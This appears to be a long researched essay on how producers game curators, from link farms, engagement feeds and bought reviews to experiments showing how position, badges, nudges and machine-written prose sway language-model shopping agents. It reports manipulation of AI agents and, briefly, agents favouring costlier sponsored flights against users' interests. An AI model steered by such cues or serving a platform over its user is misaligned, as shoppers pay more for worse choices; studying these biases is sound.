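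Making clickbait more expensive lowers quality in this model. Quality costs 1 per unit, clickbait costs c per unit, where c is less than 1, and a recommendation is worth 1. Two creators compete, and neither can settle on a fixed level of spending, because the other could spend slightly more and win. In equilibrium, each spends a random amount between 0 and 1, with all amounts equally likely, and the bigger spender wins. If clickbait is free, all of that money goes into quality. If c is 0.5, the first 0.5 goes into clickbait that users will tolerate even without any quality. After that, each unit of quality costs 1.5, because it comes with another unit of clickbait.

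| The platform recommends by | Cost of clickbait | Average quality consumed | Average user welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Engagement | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.003 |
| Engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Quality | Any | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Random choice | Any | 0 | 1 |

Immorlica and colleagues prove the pattern in the third column for identical users and any number of creators. They suggest that platforms could raise the quality people consume by publishing their metrics, since creators would no longer have to spend money working them out. The last column weakens the case for doing so, because users in this example are slightly better off when clickbait costs more to produce. More of the winning items then contain less clickbait than users would tolerate. The model defines "quality" as what the creator invested, and it can be high in an item that the user barely finds worth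 watching.

Recommending at random is better for these users than ranking by engagement. Effort then doesn't improve a creator's chance of being recommended, so creators add neither clickbait nor quality. Random recommendation is better only if users get some value from effortless content, which here is worth 1. If it is worth zero or less, users get zero value under both methods. Ranking by quality is best for users, but a platform often can't observe quality directly, so Immorlica and colleagues treat it as an idealised benchmark.

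The comparisons change when users differ in how much clickbait they tolerate. With many well-separated types of user, each creator aims at one type and can expect to win only a small share of the audience, so it has little reason to invest. Quality then collapses under engagement ranking even if clickbait takes no effort to make, and ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement, which can't happen when users are identical. If there are two types with fairly similar tolerance, engagement ranking can also produce higher welfare than random choice.

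Immorlica and colleagues cite a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users rated posts from their feeds as evidence that quality and gaming rise together. They measure gaming by the anger in a post and quality by its number of likes. The correlation was 0.13 in the engagement-based feed and 0.09 in the chronological feed, where it was practically zero for non-political posts. This evidence is weak because the correlations are small and because likes are themselves a form of engagement. The same correlation would appear if angry posts simply attracted more likes without being any better.

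The model also assumes that users can judge an item before they consume it. This is roughly true of a thumbnail that a viewer has learned to distrust, but not of a false battery-life claim, which the buyer discovers only after the purchase. If buyers can't detect gaming before they buy, producers don't need to offset it with quality. Since gaming takes less effort, the model's producers would then put all their effort into it.

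### When promotion signals quality

An old argument in the economics of advertising has a more encouraging conclusion, that heavy promotion can be a sign of quality. Suppose that winning one more buyer through promotion costs $25. The maker of a good pair of headphones earns $15 on the first sale and another $30 later from repeat purchases and recommendations. The maker of a bad pair earns only the first $15. Only the maker of the good pair can afford to promote, so a shopper who buys the most heavily promoted pair gets the good one, even if the advertisement contains no information. But if the bad pair costs so little to make that a single sale earns $60, its maker can outspend the maker of the good pair.

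*The Role of Search Engine Optimization in Search Marketing* (Berman and Katona, 2013) applies this reasoning to pure gaming, meaning techniques that raise a site's position without making it more relevant. In the model, two sites compete for the top place in a search engine that measures quality with random error, and each can pay to raise its score. A little extra effort is equally likely to win either site the top place, so the site that earns more per visitor puts in more effort.

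In an example using Berman and Katona's model, the better site leads by 1 point of quality, the error in each site's score is equally likely to be anything between −1 and 1, and raising its score by e points costs a site e²/2. Without optimisation, the better site comes first 87.5% of the time. If the better site earns 2 per visitor and the other earns 1, optimisation raises this to 92%. If those earnings are reversed, optimisation lowers it to 78%. Berman and Katona find the same pattern more generally, as long as optimisation isn't too powerful. Which case applies varies by market, because better products often have higher margins, but some scams do too.

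If the better site has bought the advertisement beside the results, visitors who can easily go on to a second link will find that site anyway. A high unpaid position is then worth less to the worse site, so it spends less on optimisation. In this version of the model, optimisation favours the better site even if that site earns less per visitor.

Berman and Katona's conclusion differs from that of muddled information because the two models make different assumptions about the score before gaming. In the simple form of muddled information, the score is perfect until producers game it, so gaming can only make it worse. Berman and Katona start with a noisy score, so there is error that gaming could correct. The formula score = η + rγ + error covers both cases. The table gives the score's correlation with quality, first for a curator that makes no errors of its own and then for one whose errors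 have three times the variance of quality.

| Correlation of quality with gaming ability | Accurate curator, r = 0, 1, 3 | Noisy curator, r = 0, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0.87, 0.69 | 0.50, 0.61, 0.63 |
| 0 | 1, 0.71, 0.32 | 0.50, 0.45, 0.28 |
| −0.5 | 1, 0.50, −0.19 | 0.50, 0.25, −0.16 |

Gaming improves the ranking only when the curator is poor at judging quality and better producers are also better at gaming the ranking (the top right-hand cell). If better producers are worse at gaming, high enough stakes make the top of the list worse than a random pick. Frankel and Kartik think this is plausible for fake reviews, since a seller who buys reviews may also cut corners on the product. A curator could in principle find out which case applies by testing a sample of products and comparing the results with what their makers spend on promotion.

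The signalling argument also holds only if promotion costs something. In *Toolflation* (2026), language-model sellers given neutral instructions wrote ordinary listings for software tools, and their descriptions still distorted the market. The paper compares this to a market for lemons, where only sellers know the quality. If a glowing description is free to write and nobody can check it, a seller can write one as easily for a bad tool as for a good one.

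A seller can make a claim of high quality credible by offering something that only an honest seller would risk. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) analyses a warrant that buyers can challenge if a product falls short of its description. In one equilibrium, sellers of high-quality goods offer the warrant, and buyers refuse any high-quality claim without one. Each high-quality trade then creates a total gain of 8, compared with 2 for a low-quality trade. This equilibrium fails if buyers take whatever is on offer, because a deceptive seller can then leave out the warrant and keep a margin of 6 on every sale.

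## What happened in web search, social feeds and star ratings

Producers have been adapting to search engines, social feeds and star ratings for years, so the models can be checked against these systems. Each relies on a different proxy. Search engines have used first words and then links, feeds use predicted engagement, and shops use the opinions of earlier buyers.

### Keyword stuffing, link farms and content farms

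AltaVista, a search engine launched in 1995, ranked pages largely by how well their words matched the query. This works as long as authors write for readers, since a page that mentions headphones twenty times is probably about headphones. But repeating a word takes almost no effort, and website owners began keyword stuffing, often with hidden text that the engine could read and visitors couldn't see. Because search engines kept their formulas secret, Deepak P and colleagues infer how the formulas worked from the tricks people used to manipulate them.

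The lasting correction came from a competitor. Google, founded in 1998, also counted links. Its PageRank algorithm gives a page credit for each link that points to it, and more credit if the linking page itself has a high score. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, explain the score as the share of time that a person who follows links at random would spend in a given place. In the usual version, this person follows a link 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random page. If a page with no incoming links scores 1, then

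score = 1 + 0.85 × (the sum, over all pages that link to it, of each page's score divided by its number of links).

Suppose a newspaper page has a score of 2,000 and links to 20 sites, one of which is a headphone shop. The link adds 0.85 × 2,000/20 = 85 points, so the shop scores 86. The owner can write anything on the shop's pages but has little control over what newspapers link to. Deepak P and colleagues mention choosing a proxy like this, which producers can hardly influence, as a general defence against Goodhart's law.

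But the owner controls any other pages he sets up. If he creates 100 pages that nobody reads, each linking only to the shop (a *link farm*), they also add 85 points. If the shop links back to all 100 pages, the random visitor keeps returning to the shop, and its score rises to about 310.

According to *The enshittification of online search?* (2025), a technical report on search quality, Google's 2012 Penguin update made link farms and purchased links less effective. Sites still buy links, however. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) reports 32 near-identical sites of mostly machine-written articles. The sites carried no advertisements, and all of them linked to customers of a Russian network called SAPE. The customers pay for the links to improve their search rankings.

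Content farms were harder to define as cheating because their articles were real, though poor. They published large numbers of cheap articles on whatever people searched for. Google's 2011 Panda update lowered the rank of such sites and gave website owners a reason to write original material. *The enshittification of online search?* describes the aims of both updates but doesn't measure their effects.

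Links may still protect searchers somewhat. Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 27.5% on the least-linked sites and 11.6% on the most-linked ones. AI text isn't necessarily bad, and a local hairdresser may have good reasons to use it.

### A year of searches for the best products

Many people have complained in recent years that Google's results are full of pages written for its ranking software. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, using 7,392 searches such as "best headphones" and "best anvils". They collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results, first in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. For comparison, they ran the same searches on ChatNoir,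 a research engine that searches a fixed collection of pages, ClueWeb22, mainly by matching words.

Many of the results contained affiliate links, which pay a site a commission when a reader clicks and buys something. A high rank can therefore earn the site money even if nobody there has tested the headphones. The table shows how common these links were, how many pages looked like product reviews, and how many of the sites that appeared most often were spam.

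| | Pages with affiliate links | Pages that look like reviews | Spam among the most frequent sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (through Startpage) | 29% | 54% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 59% | 23% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% | 31% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 39% | 3% |
| ClueWeb22 as a whole | 2.35% | 7% | – |

Bevendorff and colleagues write in their abstract that most search results use affiliate marketing, but in the first column the share is below half for every search engine.

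Bevendorff and colleagues then averaged the features of all pages at each rank on Google and Bing. Higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links, with a correlation of −0.99 between rank number and the average number of links. They were also longer, easier to read and more repetitive, and had more headings for the amount of text. The researchers consider the repetition and simplicity signs of low-quality, perhaps mass-produced, writing. Many of the "reviews" they examined individually were lists of products with a little filler text for each. Of the 45 sites that appeared most often in Google's results, they classed only one as an authentic review site, 14 as magazines, seven as farms producing low-effort reviews and four as outright spam.

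Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking during the study. After the updates of August and September 2022, several spam sites disappeared, and the number of affiliate links fell sharply on the pages that had the most. That number fell again after updates in February and April 2023, but affiliate pages slowly recovered between updates. Google's results still had somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the study than at the beginning. Bing started out worse but improved more. Its 95th percentile of affiliate links per page fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023. Vocabulary nevertheless became less varied on all three engines over the year.

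Google's ranking of affiliate pages also changed late in the year. For most of the year, the average page had about 0.2 fewer affiliate links with each step down the results. In the last two collections, the drop was only 0.07 per step.

The correlation of −0.99 is calculated from averages, so it makes the relationship look much stronger than it is for individual pages. Suppose the number of affiliate links varies from page to page with a standard deviation of 8, a figure invented for this example. A slope of 0.2 links per rank then gives a correlation of only about −0.14 for individual pages. Averaging thousands of pages at each rank removes nearly all of this variation and leaves an almost perfect line. Bevendorff and colleagues point out that their measures can't predict the rank of a single page.

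Reviews were also more common at the top of the results, and reviews are the pages most likely to have affiliate links. A search engine that was good at finding reviews for people who wanted them would produce much the same pattern. The same problem weakens the comparison with ChatNoir, because Google returned 1.6 times as many affiliate pages but also 1.4 times as many reviews.

No readers rated the pages in this study. Short sentences and simple words may be what a shopper wants, and longer texts naturally repeat more words. An earlier user study of medical websites, which Bevendorff and colleagues cite, gives better evidence of people's judgements. Users saw less expertise in the pages that were more heavily optimised for search engines. Bevendorff and colleagues' own data start in 2022, long after website owners began optimising for Google, so they can't show whether Google's results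 were better in 2010.

### Search results since 2023

Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, ran 1.4 million Google searches in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. Only about a third of the pages returned in one round appeared again for the same search in the next. Google completed three core updates and two spam updates over this period, yet the average quality score of the websites it returned only rose from 0.782 to 0.792. The searches came from social media posts that urged people to look something up, often about politics or conspiracy theories, so the results may not apply to product searches. The score also rates whole websites, so a newspaper with reliable news can score well even if it publishes a careless list of the ten best headphones. This limits what the score can show about the product searches, where magazines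 were the most common newcomers among the top sites.

He and Govindan looked at machine-written sites on Bing in 2025, using the titles of 10,000 how-to articles as searches. Of the 18,169 sites they could classify, 13.6% consisted mostly of machine-written text. The true share is probably higher because the detector misses text from newer models. Bing barely penalised the machine-written sites, which had a median rank of 12, compared with 11 for other sites. Many of them had taken over old web addresses. One address that had belonged to a nonprofit research centre now hosted blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. The finding concerns authorship, not quality, and some of these sites might give readers good advice.

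Which search engine looks better depends on the measure. Bing had more spam than Google in the product searches, but *The enshittification of online search?* rates Bing higher for programming advice. The paper compared the two engines using 1,467 questions about the programming language Python in October 2023. It judged quality by how high each engine placed Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers vote on answers. Stack Overflow's average rank was 1.9 on Bing and 2.8 on Google.

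### Engagement and anger in social feeds

In January 2018 Facebook changed its feed to favour "meaningful social interactions". Its proxy for these was a points system, according to internal documents the Wall Street Journal reported on in 2021. A like was worth one point, a plain reshare five and a substantial comment as many as 30. A post that started an argument could easily outscore one that people enjoyed without commenting or resharing.

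Facebook's own researchers found that publishers and political parties were making their posts angrier in response to a change in its algorithm. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Facebook's data scientists warned of unhealthy effects on news and politics, and the company later weakened part of the formula for political and health posts. This is unusually direct evidence of adaptation, because the people making the posts named the algorithm as the reason. But it is their own account, and Polish politics might have become nastier anyway.

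Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied how an engagement ranking selects from existing posts. Twitter's algorithm predicted whether a user would, for example, reply to a tweet, share it or linger on it. In February 2023, 806 users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each user followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

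The algorithm chose tweets that were 0.47 standard deviations angrier than those in the chronological feed. If anger follows a bell curve, a random tweet from the algorithm's feed is angrier than a random chronological one about 63% of the time. The algorithm's tweets were also more hostile to the other political side and left readers with a lower opinion of that side.

Users also said whether they wanted more tweets like each one. Overall, they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations, or about 52% of the time when compared with tweets from the chronological feed. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological feed by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm switched on. So engagement was a poor guide to what people said they wanted from political tweets, but overall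 they did not rate the algorithm's feed worse than the chronological one.

This gap arises from the ranking alone, because both feeds drew on tweets that people had already written. The design would miss most of the harm caused by writers adapting to the algorithm. Suppose 20% of recent tweets are angry, compared with 40% of tweets in the algorithm's feed. If writers learn that anger gets attention, the figures might rise to 30% and 50%. Readers would see more anger in both feeds, but the difference would still be 20 points. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, the long-term effect may be larger than the one they measured.

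Two experiments on users' attitudes also could not show what happens when a platform changes everybody's feed and millions of people adjust what they write. One, a large study of Facebook and Instagram cited by Milli and colleagues, changed people's feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on how they felt about political opponents. The other, cited in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down, and users' hostility towards the other side rose or fell accordingly.

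Milli and colleagues also tried to correct the algorithm's feed. They took the roughly 20 tweets each user had rated and built a new feed from the ten the user most wanted to see. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. With only 20 tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, there may have been few polite ones from the other side.

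A platform also has to want to correct its measures. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young US adults arranged news feeds for imaginary users. They thought that engagement measures persist because they suit the platforms' business, not because they reflect what users value.

### Bought reviews and generous ratings

Online shops use customers' ratings as a proxy for quality, and sellers can buy those ratings. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) traced the market for Amazon reviews to private Facebook groups. It identified about 23 such groups on an average day in 2020, with roughly 16,000 members each. A seller posts a picture of a product and asks for reviews. The reviewer finds the product by searching Amazon, buys it, waits about ten days, posts a detailed five-star review and then gets a refund through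 PayPal. For about 15% of the products, sellers also offered a commission, typically around $6. Because the reviewer bought the product on Amazon, Amazon marks the review as a verified purchase.

Research assistants followed about 1,500 of these products. Almost none of the sellers were well-known brands, but their products had slightly higher average ratings than comparable ones, and many already had plenty of reviews. After a seller started buying reviews, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled, and the product rose in Amazon's search results and sold more. The average rating fell back within two to four weeks. Sales stayed higher for longer but dropped considerably once the seller stopped buying reviews.

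Sellers might buy reviews just when they expect a good season, or cut prices at the same time, and either could raise sales. To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues used a short period in which Amazon deleted large numbers of them. Sellers who had bought reviews just before the deletions behaved like other sellers who bought reviews, but their products got little benefit from them. The comparison showed that the reviews themselves caused a significant increase in sales.

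The study also tests the idea that heavy promotion signals quality. If fake reviews were bought mainly by sellers of good new products, shoppers might even benefit. But after sellers stopped buying them, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for young products. Some of that rise occurred because bought five-star reviews were no longer diluting the bad ones. Still, the new one-star reviews focused more on product quality, which suggests that buyers had expected something better. He and colleagues conclude that sellers use fake reviews mostly for low-quality products and that buyers are harmed, though they recognise that ratings are an imperfect measure of welfare.

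Amazon deleted about half of these products' reviews. It seems to have chosen the right ones, but took more than 100 days on average to delete them.

Ratings can also lose information without any fraud. The economists Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden studied an online labour market where workers' public ratings rose for years, by more than improvements in their work could explain. Clients didn't like to damage a worker's prospects, and many who privately told the marketplace they were dissatisfied still gave high public ratings. When the marketplace began to show the private scores to future clients, those scores started to rise too. Because ratings stop at five stars, rising ratings make good and excellent workers look the same. The rise is drift only to the extent that workers pressed for high ratings, and the rest came from clients' kindness.

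### Music streams without listeners

Streaming services count plays, which feed into charts and recommendations and determine how much each rights holder earns. A fraudster can upload songs and have software play them. If such plays make up 2% of the total and nobody notices, $20,000 of every $1 million in royalties goes to people who may have no listeners.

AI makes the songs very cheap to produce. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that Deezer, a French streaming service, now receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. But they attract only 1% to 3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If that share still holds, genuine listening to AI tracks could be as low as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. The direct victims are mainly other musicians, who would lose royalties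 if the fraud went undetected.

Deezer pays no royalties on streams it detects as manipulated, whoever made the music. It also labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. In October it announced a switch, due by the end of 2026, that will let users remove these tracks from search results. The company sells its detection technology to others, so it has some incentive to present the problem as large.

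Some AI music does reach listeners. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that 74% of streaming users believed their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Deezer checked the playlists of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026, and nearly 57% had at least one such track. Even if only one song in 500 were AI-generated, a random collection of 500 songs would have a 63% chance of containing at least one. How much listeners lose is unclear, since 97% of people in Deezer's 2025 survey couldn't tell AI songs from human ones. Still, 72% of streaming users in the 2026 survey wanted their service to tell them when it recommends AI-generated music.

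### Slow corrections and missing ones

Gaming can be profitable even when the curator eventually catches it. Suppose a headphone maker refunds 20 buyers $60 each for five-star reviews, and earns an extra $50 a day for the next 30 days. It spends $1,200 and earns $1,500. The maker loses $700 if the shop deletes the reviews after 10 days, but if the shop takes 100 days, the maker keeps its $300 profit and can start again with another product. The spam sites in the product searches seem to have worked similarly. Most of those that Bevendorff and colleagues identified were gone by the end of the year, but other sites had replaced them.

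A curator can remove fake reviews, link farms and fraudulent streams without taking away anything people wanted. Angry posts are different because both the posts and the responses to them are genuine. A platform can only discourage them by changing what it rewards, but Twitter's existing formula kept people on the site for longer. Low-effort product reviews fall in between. Even the two researchers who classified the websites by hand disagreed several times about whether a site was a magazine or a review farm.

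## What language-model curators reward that people do not

A language model that chooses headphones has no written formula like PageRank or Facebook's points system, so researchers have to infer what affects its choices. They change only one thing in a listing and record how often the model chooses differently.

Some of these changes add no information about the product, such as moving a listing from the bottom of the page to the top or replacing "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it". Any effect such a change has on the model's choice is entirely discrepancy. Ratings and badges are harder to classify because they can carry information about quality.

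### A mock shop with random pages

Allouah and colleagues call their mock shop and its shopping agent ACES, short for Agentic e-CommercE Simulator. For their main experiment, they took eight Amazon listings in each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, and generated 500 versions of each category's page. In each version, they shuffled the products, randomly changed their prices, ratings and review counts, and gave random products the tags "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" or "Only X Remaining". Because they assigned positions and tags at random, any advantage for products in a certain position or with a certain tag had to come from the position or tag itself.

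They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which each listing has an attractiveness U and

chance of selection = e^U / (the sum of e^U over all eight listings).

U is the sum of contributions from the product itself and its position, tags, price, rating and number of reviews. A badge that adds β to U multiplies the odds of selection by e^β. For Claude Sonnet 4, the Overall Pick badge has a β of 1.06, so it multiplies the odds by 2.9. A listing that would otherwise win 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9. The badge raises these to 2.9 to 9, or a 24% chance.

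The first two rows of the table follow from the fitted coefficients and show how often a listing would win if all eight products were identical. A model without position bias would choose each 12.5% of the time. The other rows apply to a listing that would otherwise win 10% of the time.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the best place on the page | 27% | 37% | 20% |
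| In the worst place | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| With an "Overall Pick" badge | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| With a "Sponsored" tag | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| With 0.1 more stars | 15% | 20% | 16% |

Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini all favoured the top row, but Claude favoured the second column, GPT-4.1 the first and Gemini the third. Telling them to ignore position made little difference. Position still mattered when the researchers replaced the web page with a ranked list in plain text, so the bias doesn't come from how the models process images.

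The models also made mistakes on choices with an obvious right answer. In one test, all eight listings were identical except that one was 1% cheaper. Claude Sonnet 3.5 chose a more expensive one 64% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 9% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 almost never did. When one listing was rated 0.1 stars higher than the others, GPT-4o failed to choose it 72% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 failed 29% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose it. In some failures, the model's explanation was that the lower price might be a display error, or that it had chosen the standard price.

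During the project, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. When the researchers ran the same listings through both, the most frequently chosen office lamp and toilet paper changed, and one Fitbit watch's share fell by 25 percentage points. None of the products had become better or worse. The preview slightly favoured the bottom row, while the release clearly favoured the top one. If the lamps were about equally good, the switch did not hurt buyers, but a lamp's popularity with either version was then weak evidence of its quality.

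### Which effects cost buyers money

When a model misses the cheaper of two identical products, the buyer loses money, but a 1% mistake on $129 headphones costs her only $1.29. A model's preference for certain positions on the page can cost her far more. With Claude Sonnet 4, a seller could charge a little over twice as much in the top row as in the bottom row and make as many sales. With Gemini, the seller could charge only 17% more. Some preference for the top row may be sensible in a real shop, where the order often reflects relevance or sales, but that can't explain why one model prefers the first column and another the third.

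GPT-4.1 favored high ratings more than is reasonable. It treated an extra 0.1 stars as worth a 67% higher price, so it would be as likely to choose the headphones at $216 with 4.6 stars as at $129 with 4.5. *Navigating by the stars* found that the product with the higher user rating did better in laboratory tests only 57% of the time, so this seems a bad trade for nearly anyone. Overall, though, the models were about as sensitive to price as human shoppers. A 1% increase in price reduced a listing's sales by about 1.6% to 2.2%.

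The Overall Pick badge offset a price increase of 65% to 138%, depending on the model. The experiment assigned the badge at random, so it was no guide to which product was better. A real shop might give it to reliable, well-priced products, and an agent that followed it would then often choose well. But even an informative badge would hardly justify Gemini's 138%, which is equivalent to paying $307 for $129 headphones.

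The penalty for sponsored listings could help or harm buyers, depending on whether the better sellers are the ones who pay for promotion, as in Berman and Katona's model of search engine optimisation. The penalty may also disappear when an assistant has reasons to serve the platform. Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026) describes a Princeton and University of Washington study of flight booking in which the user's interests conflicted with the platform's. Of 23 models, 15 favoured a more expensive sponsored flight in over half of cases.

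Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured more directly how much a sales pitch is worth. They showed a model two closely matched pairs of headphones, or two closely matched coffee machines, added one sentence to one product's description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, six of the added sentences looked equally powerful, each winning at least 95% of choices. But the price increases needed to offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or about $2 to $28 on the $129 headphones.

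Wording the same return rate differently produced one of the largest premiums. This is the clearest loss in the study, since the buyer pays extra for a fact she would have had anyway. "Chosen by over 10,000 customers", if true, might at least be evidence that the product is good. Most of the models studied are fairly old, but they also include Jev, which outputs a probability for each choice instead of generating text. Most of the sentences had little effect on Jev, though the strongest claims about sales still influenced it.

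### What changed in newer models

All three models in the ACES table are out of date. In a later poster, Allouah and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. A product's position still affected their choices, but the effect differed by model. Sponsored tags still made a product less likely to be chosen, and the platform's endorsement still made it more likely. The poster reports only the directions of these effects, so it doesn't show whether they shrank.

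*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measures how much nudges affect the choices of 17 models, including GPT-5, and 30 people. Each agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to put one product in the cart. In some trials, one page had a *nudge*, an extra sentence such as "This product is a best seller!" or an offer of two for the price of one. Both models and people saw pairs that could differ somewhat in rating and price, but only models also saw pairs in which both were equal.

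The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of selection.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen first, ordinary pairs | −10 | +8 | +17 | +4 |
| Seen first, equal rating and price | −40 | −14 | −5 | – |
| Higher rating, ordinary pairs | +34 | +43 | +62 | +5 |
| Lower price, ordinary pairs | +32 | +32 | +25 | +9 |
| Nudge, ordinary pairs | +31 | +30 | +13 | +10 |
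| Nudge, equal rating and price | +62 | +57 | +53 | – |

Nudges lost much of their influence on ordinary pairs, where GPT-5 was only slightly more susceptible than people, but remained nearly as strong on equal pairs. An agent with no other reason to prefer one option loses little by following a nudge, and two for the price of one is a real benefit, so the result on equal pairs is less worrying than it looks.

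Order bias also shrank on pairs with equal ratings and prices, but GPT-5 still favoured the first product by 17 points on ordinary pairs. The improvement was not general, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, released the same year as GPT-5, had a 47-point bias against the first product on equal pairs.

Dependence on ratings, by contrast, nearly doubled between GPT-4o and GPT-5, and it is by far the largest difference between the models and people. Averaged over all 17 models, a higher rating added 48 points, compared with 5 for people, and a nudge added 15, compared with 10. The human figures are rough, since each person made only 50 choices and only the effect of nudges was statistically significant. But sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 points. A producer who can buy five-star reviews would influence one of these models more easily than a human shopper.

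The agent's response to nudges depended strongly on what it was told about the user. Nudges from experts had almost no influence when the instructions said that the user didn't trust experts, but the agent followed them almost every time when the instructions said that the user valued expert advice. A shopper can therefore turn off a bias she knows about, but the agent may give too much weight to what she says. If the commuter mentions a tight budget, she may get the cheapest pair even when a slightly more expensive one has much better ratings.

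Machines and people sometimes respond to the same things. In later work on product images, Cherep and colleagues found that edits designed to attract AI models also influenced people.

Commercial chatbots add another source of error because they can recommend different products when asked the same question. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) found this by repeating requests to several systems. ChatGPT still stated a first-person preference in 79% of the answers that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini. This wording makes a recommendation look like a settled judgement, even though asking again might well have produced a different one.

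### A shared taste for model-written text

In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models favour products described by other models. For each product, GPT-4 first reduced the human description to a list of features. A model then wrote a new description from the list, so both versions drew on the same facts. Another model saw the two side by side and had to recommend one for a client, even if the products seemed identical. Each pair appeared in both orders.

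The final version of the study, published in PNAS in 2025, covered 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, with five models as both writers and choosers. Żatuchin recalculated the results from the public data in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026). Depending on the model, the choosers preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges preferred them 36% of the time. For GPT-3.5's descriptions, the figures were 55% to 76% for the models and 29% for people. Averaged over all five writers, the models chose machine-written text 78% of the time for products, 61% for papers and 63% for films.

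The result for papers is less clear evidence of bias because, in the 2024 version, human judges also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, choosing them 60% of the time. GPT-4 may have written better abstracts. Laurito and colleagues called that experiment inconclusive.

Choosing either description in the product experiment does no harm, because both are of the same item. In a real shop, a model could choose the worse headphones because they have a polished description by GPT-4, while the better ones have a plain description by their maker. Laurito and colleagues admit that the models may have noticed something useful that people missed, but think it more likely that machine-written prose triggers a bias peculiar to the models.

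The human comparison is the weak point. The judges in the 2024 version were research assistants rather than shoppers, and the paper describes their part as preliminary. PNAS later published a letter about the finding's broader implications for decision-making systems, and a reply from Laurito and colleagues about the datasets, the human judges and future tests.

Position bias probably makes the preference for machine-written descriptions look smaller than it is. Suppose a model picks the first description 80% of the time regardless of content, and picks the machine-written one in 90% of the remaining cases. Because each pair appears in both orders, the model picks the machine-written description only 58% of the time overall (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90%).

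Żatuchin set out to test whether each model favours its own writing. If so, GPT-4 would choose GPT-4's descriptions more often than their general appeal and its general tendency to choose machine-written text would predict. For products, the models chose their own descriptions over human ones 78.8% of the time, and other models' descriptions over human ones 77.5% of the time. Żatuchin reassigned the choosers' labels in all 120 possible ways, and 29 of them produced a gap at least as large, so the gap could be due to chance.

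Across products, papers and films, the estimated preference for a model's own text was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The study would very probably have detected a preference of 5 points, so a large one is unlikely, but it can't rule out a small one. The estimate for films was higher, at 5.4 points, but the film data were also the noisiest. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but the calculation uses public data and is easy to check.

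Because the models share a preference for machine-written text, a producer can write one description that appeals to many curators. If each model preferred its own prose, a headphone maker would need one description for shoppers who use ChatGPT and another for those who use Claude. The commuter also gains less from asking a second model than she might expect, because all five models have the same preference. Laurito and colleagues warn that paying for a language model could become a kind of tax on taking part in the market.

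All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so these experiments can't show whether current ones have the same preferences. Work by Wu and colleagues on AI search engines, cited by Żatuchin, gives some sign that they do. It found that Gemini, GPT and Claude shared 79% to 84% of their rules for preferring web content.

Models that prefer similar prose can still choose different products. In the ACES experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it only about 25% of the time. The effect of wording can also vary between models. When an AI system rewrote a mousepad's title to appeal to GPT-4.1, the mousepad gained 22 points with that model but only 5 with Claude Sonnet 4.

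### Established brands at higher prices

Most of these experiments leave the whole decision to the machine. In a 2026 article for ProMarket, Zac and Gal describe a laboratory experiment in which people used chatbots but made the purchase themselves. Each of 265 participants had €15 to spend on an item of clothing from Amazon and could keep the change. One group used ordinary online search, and the others used ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive items.

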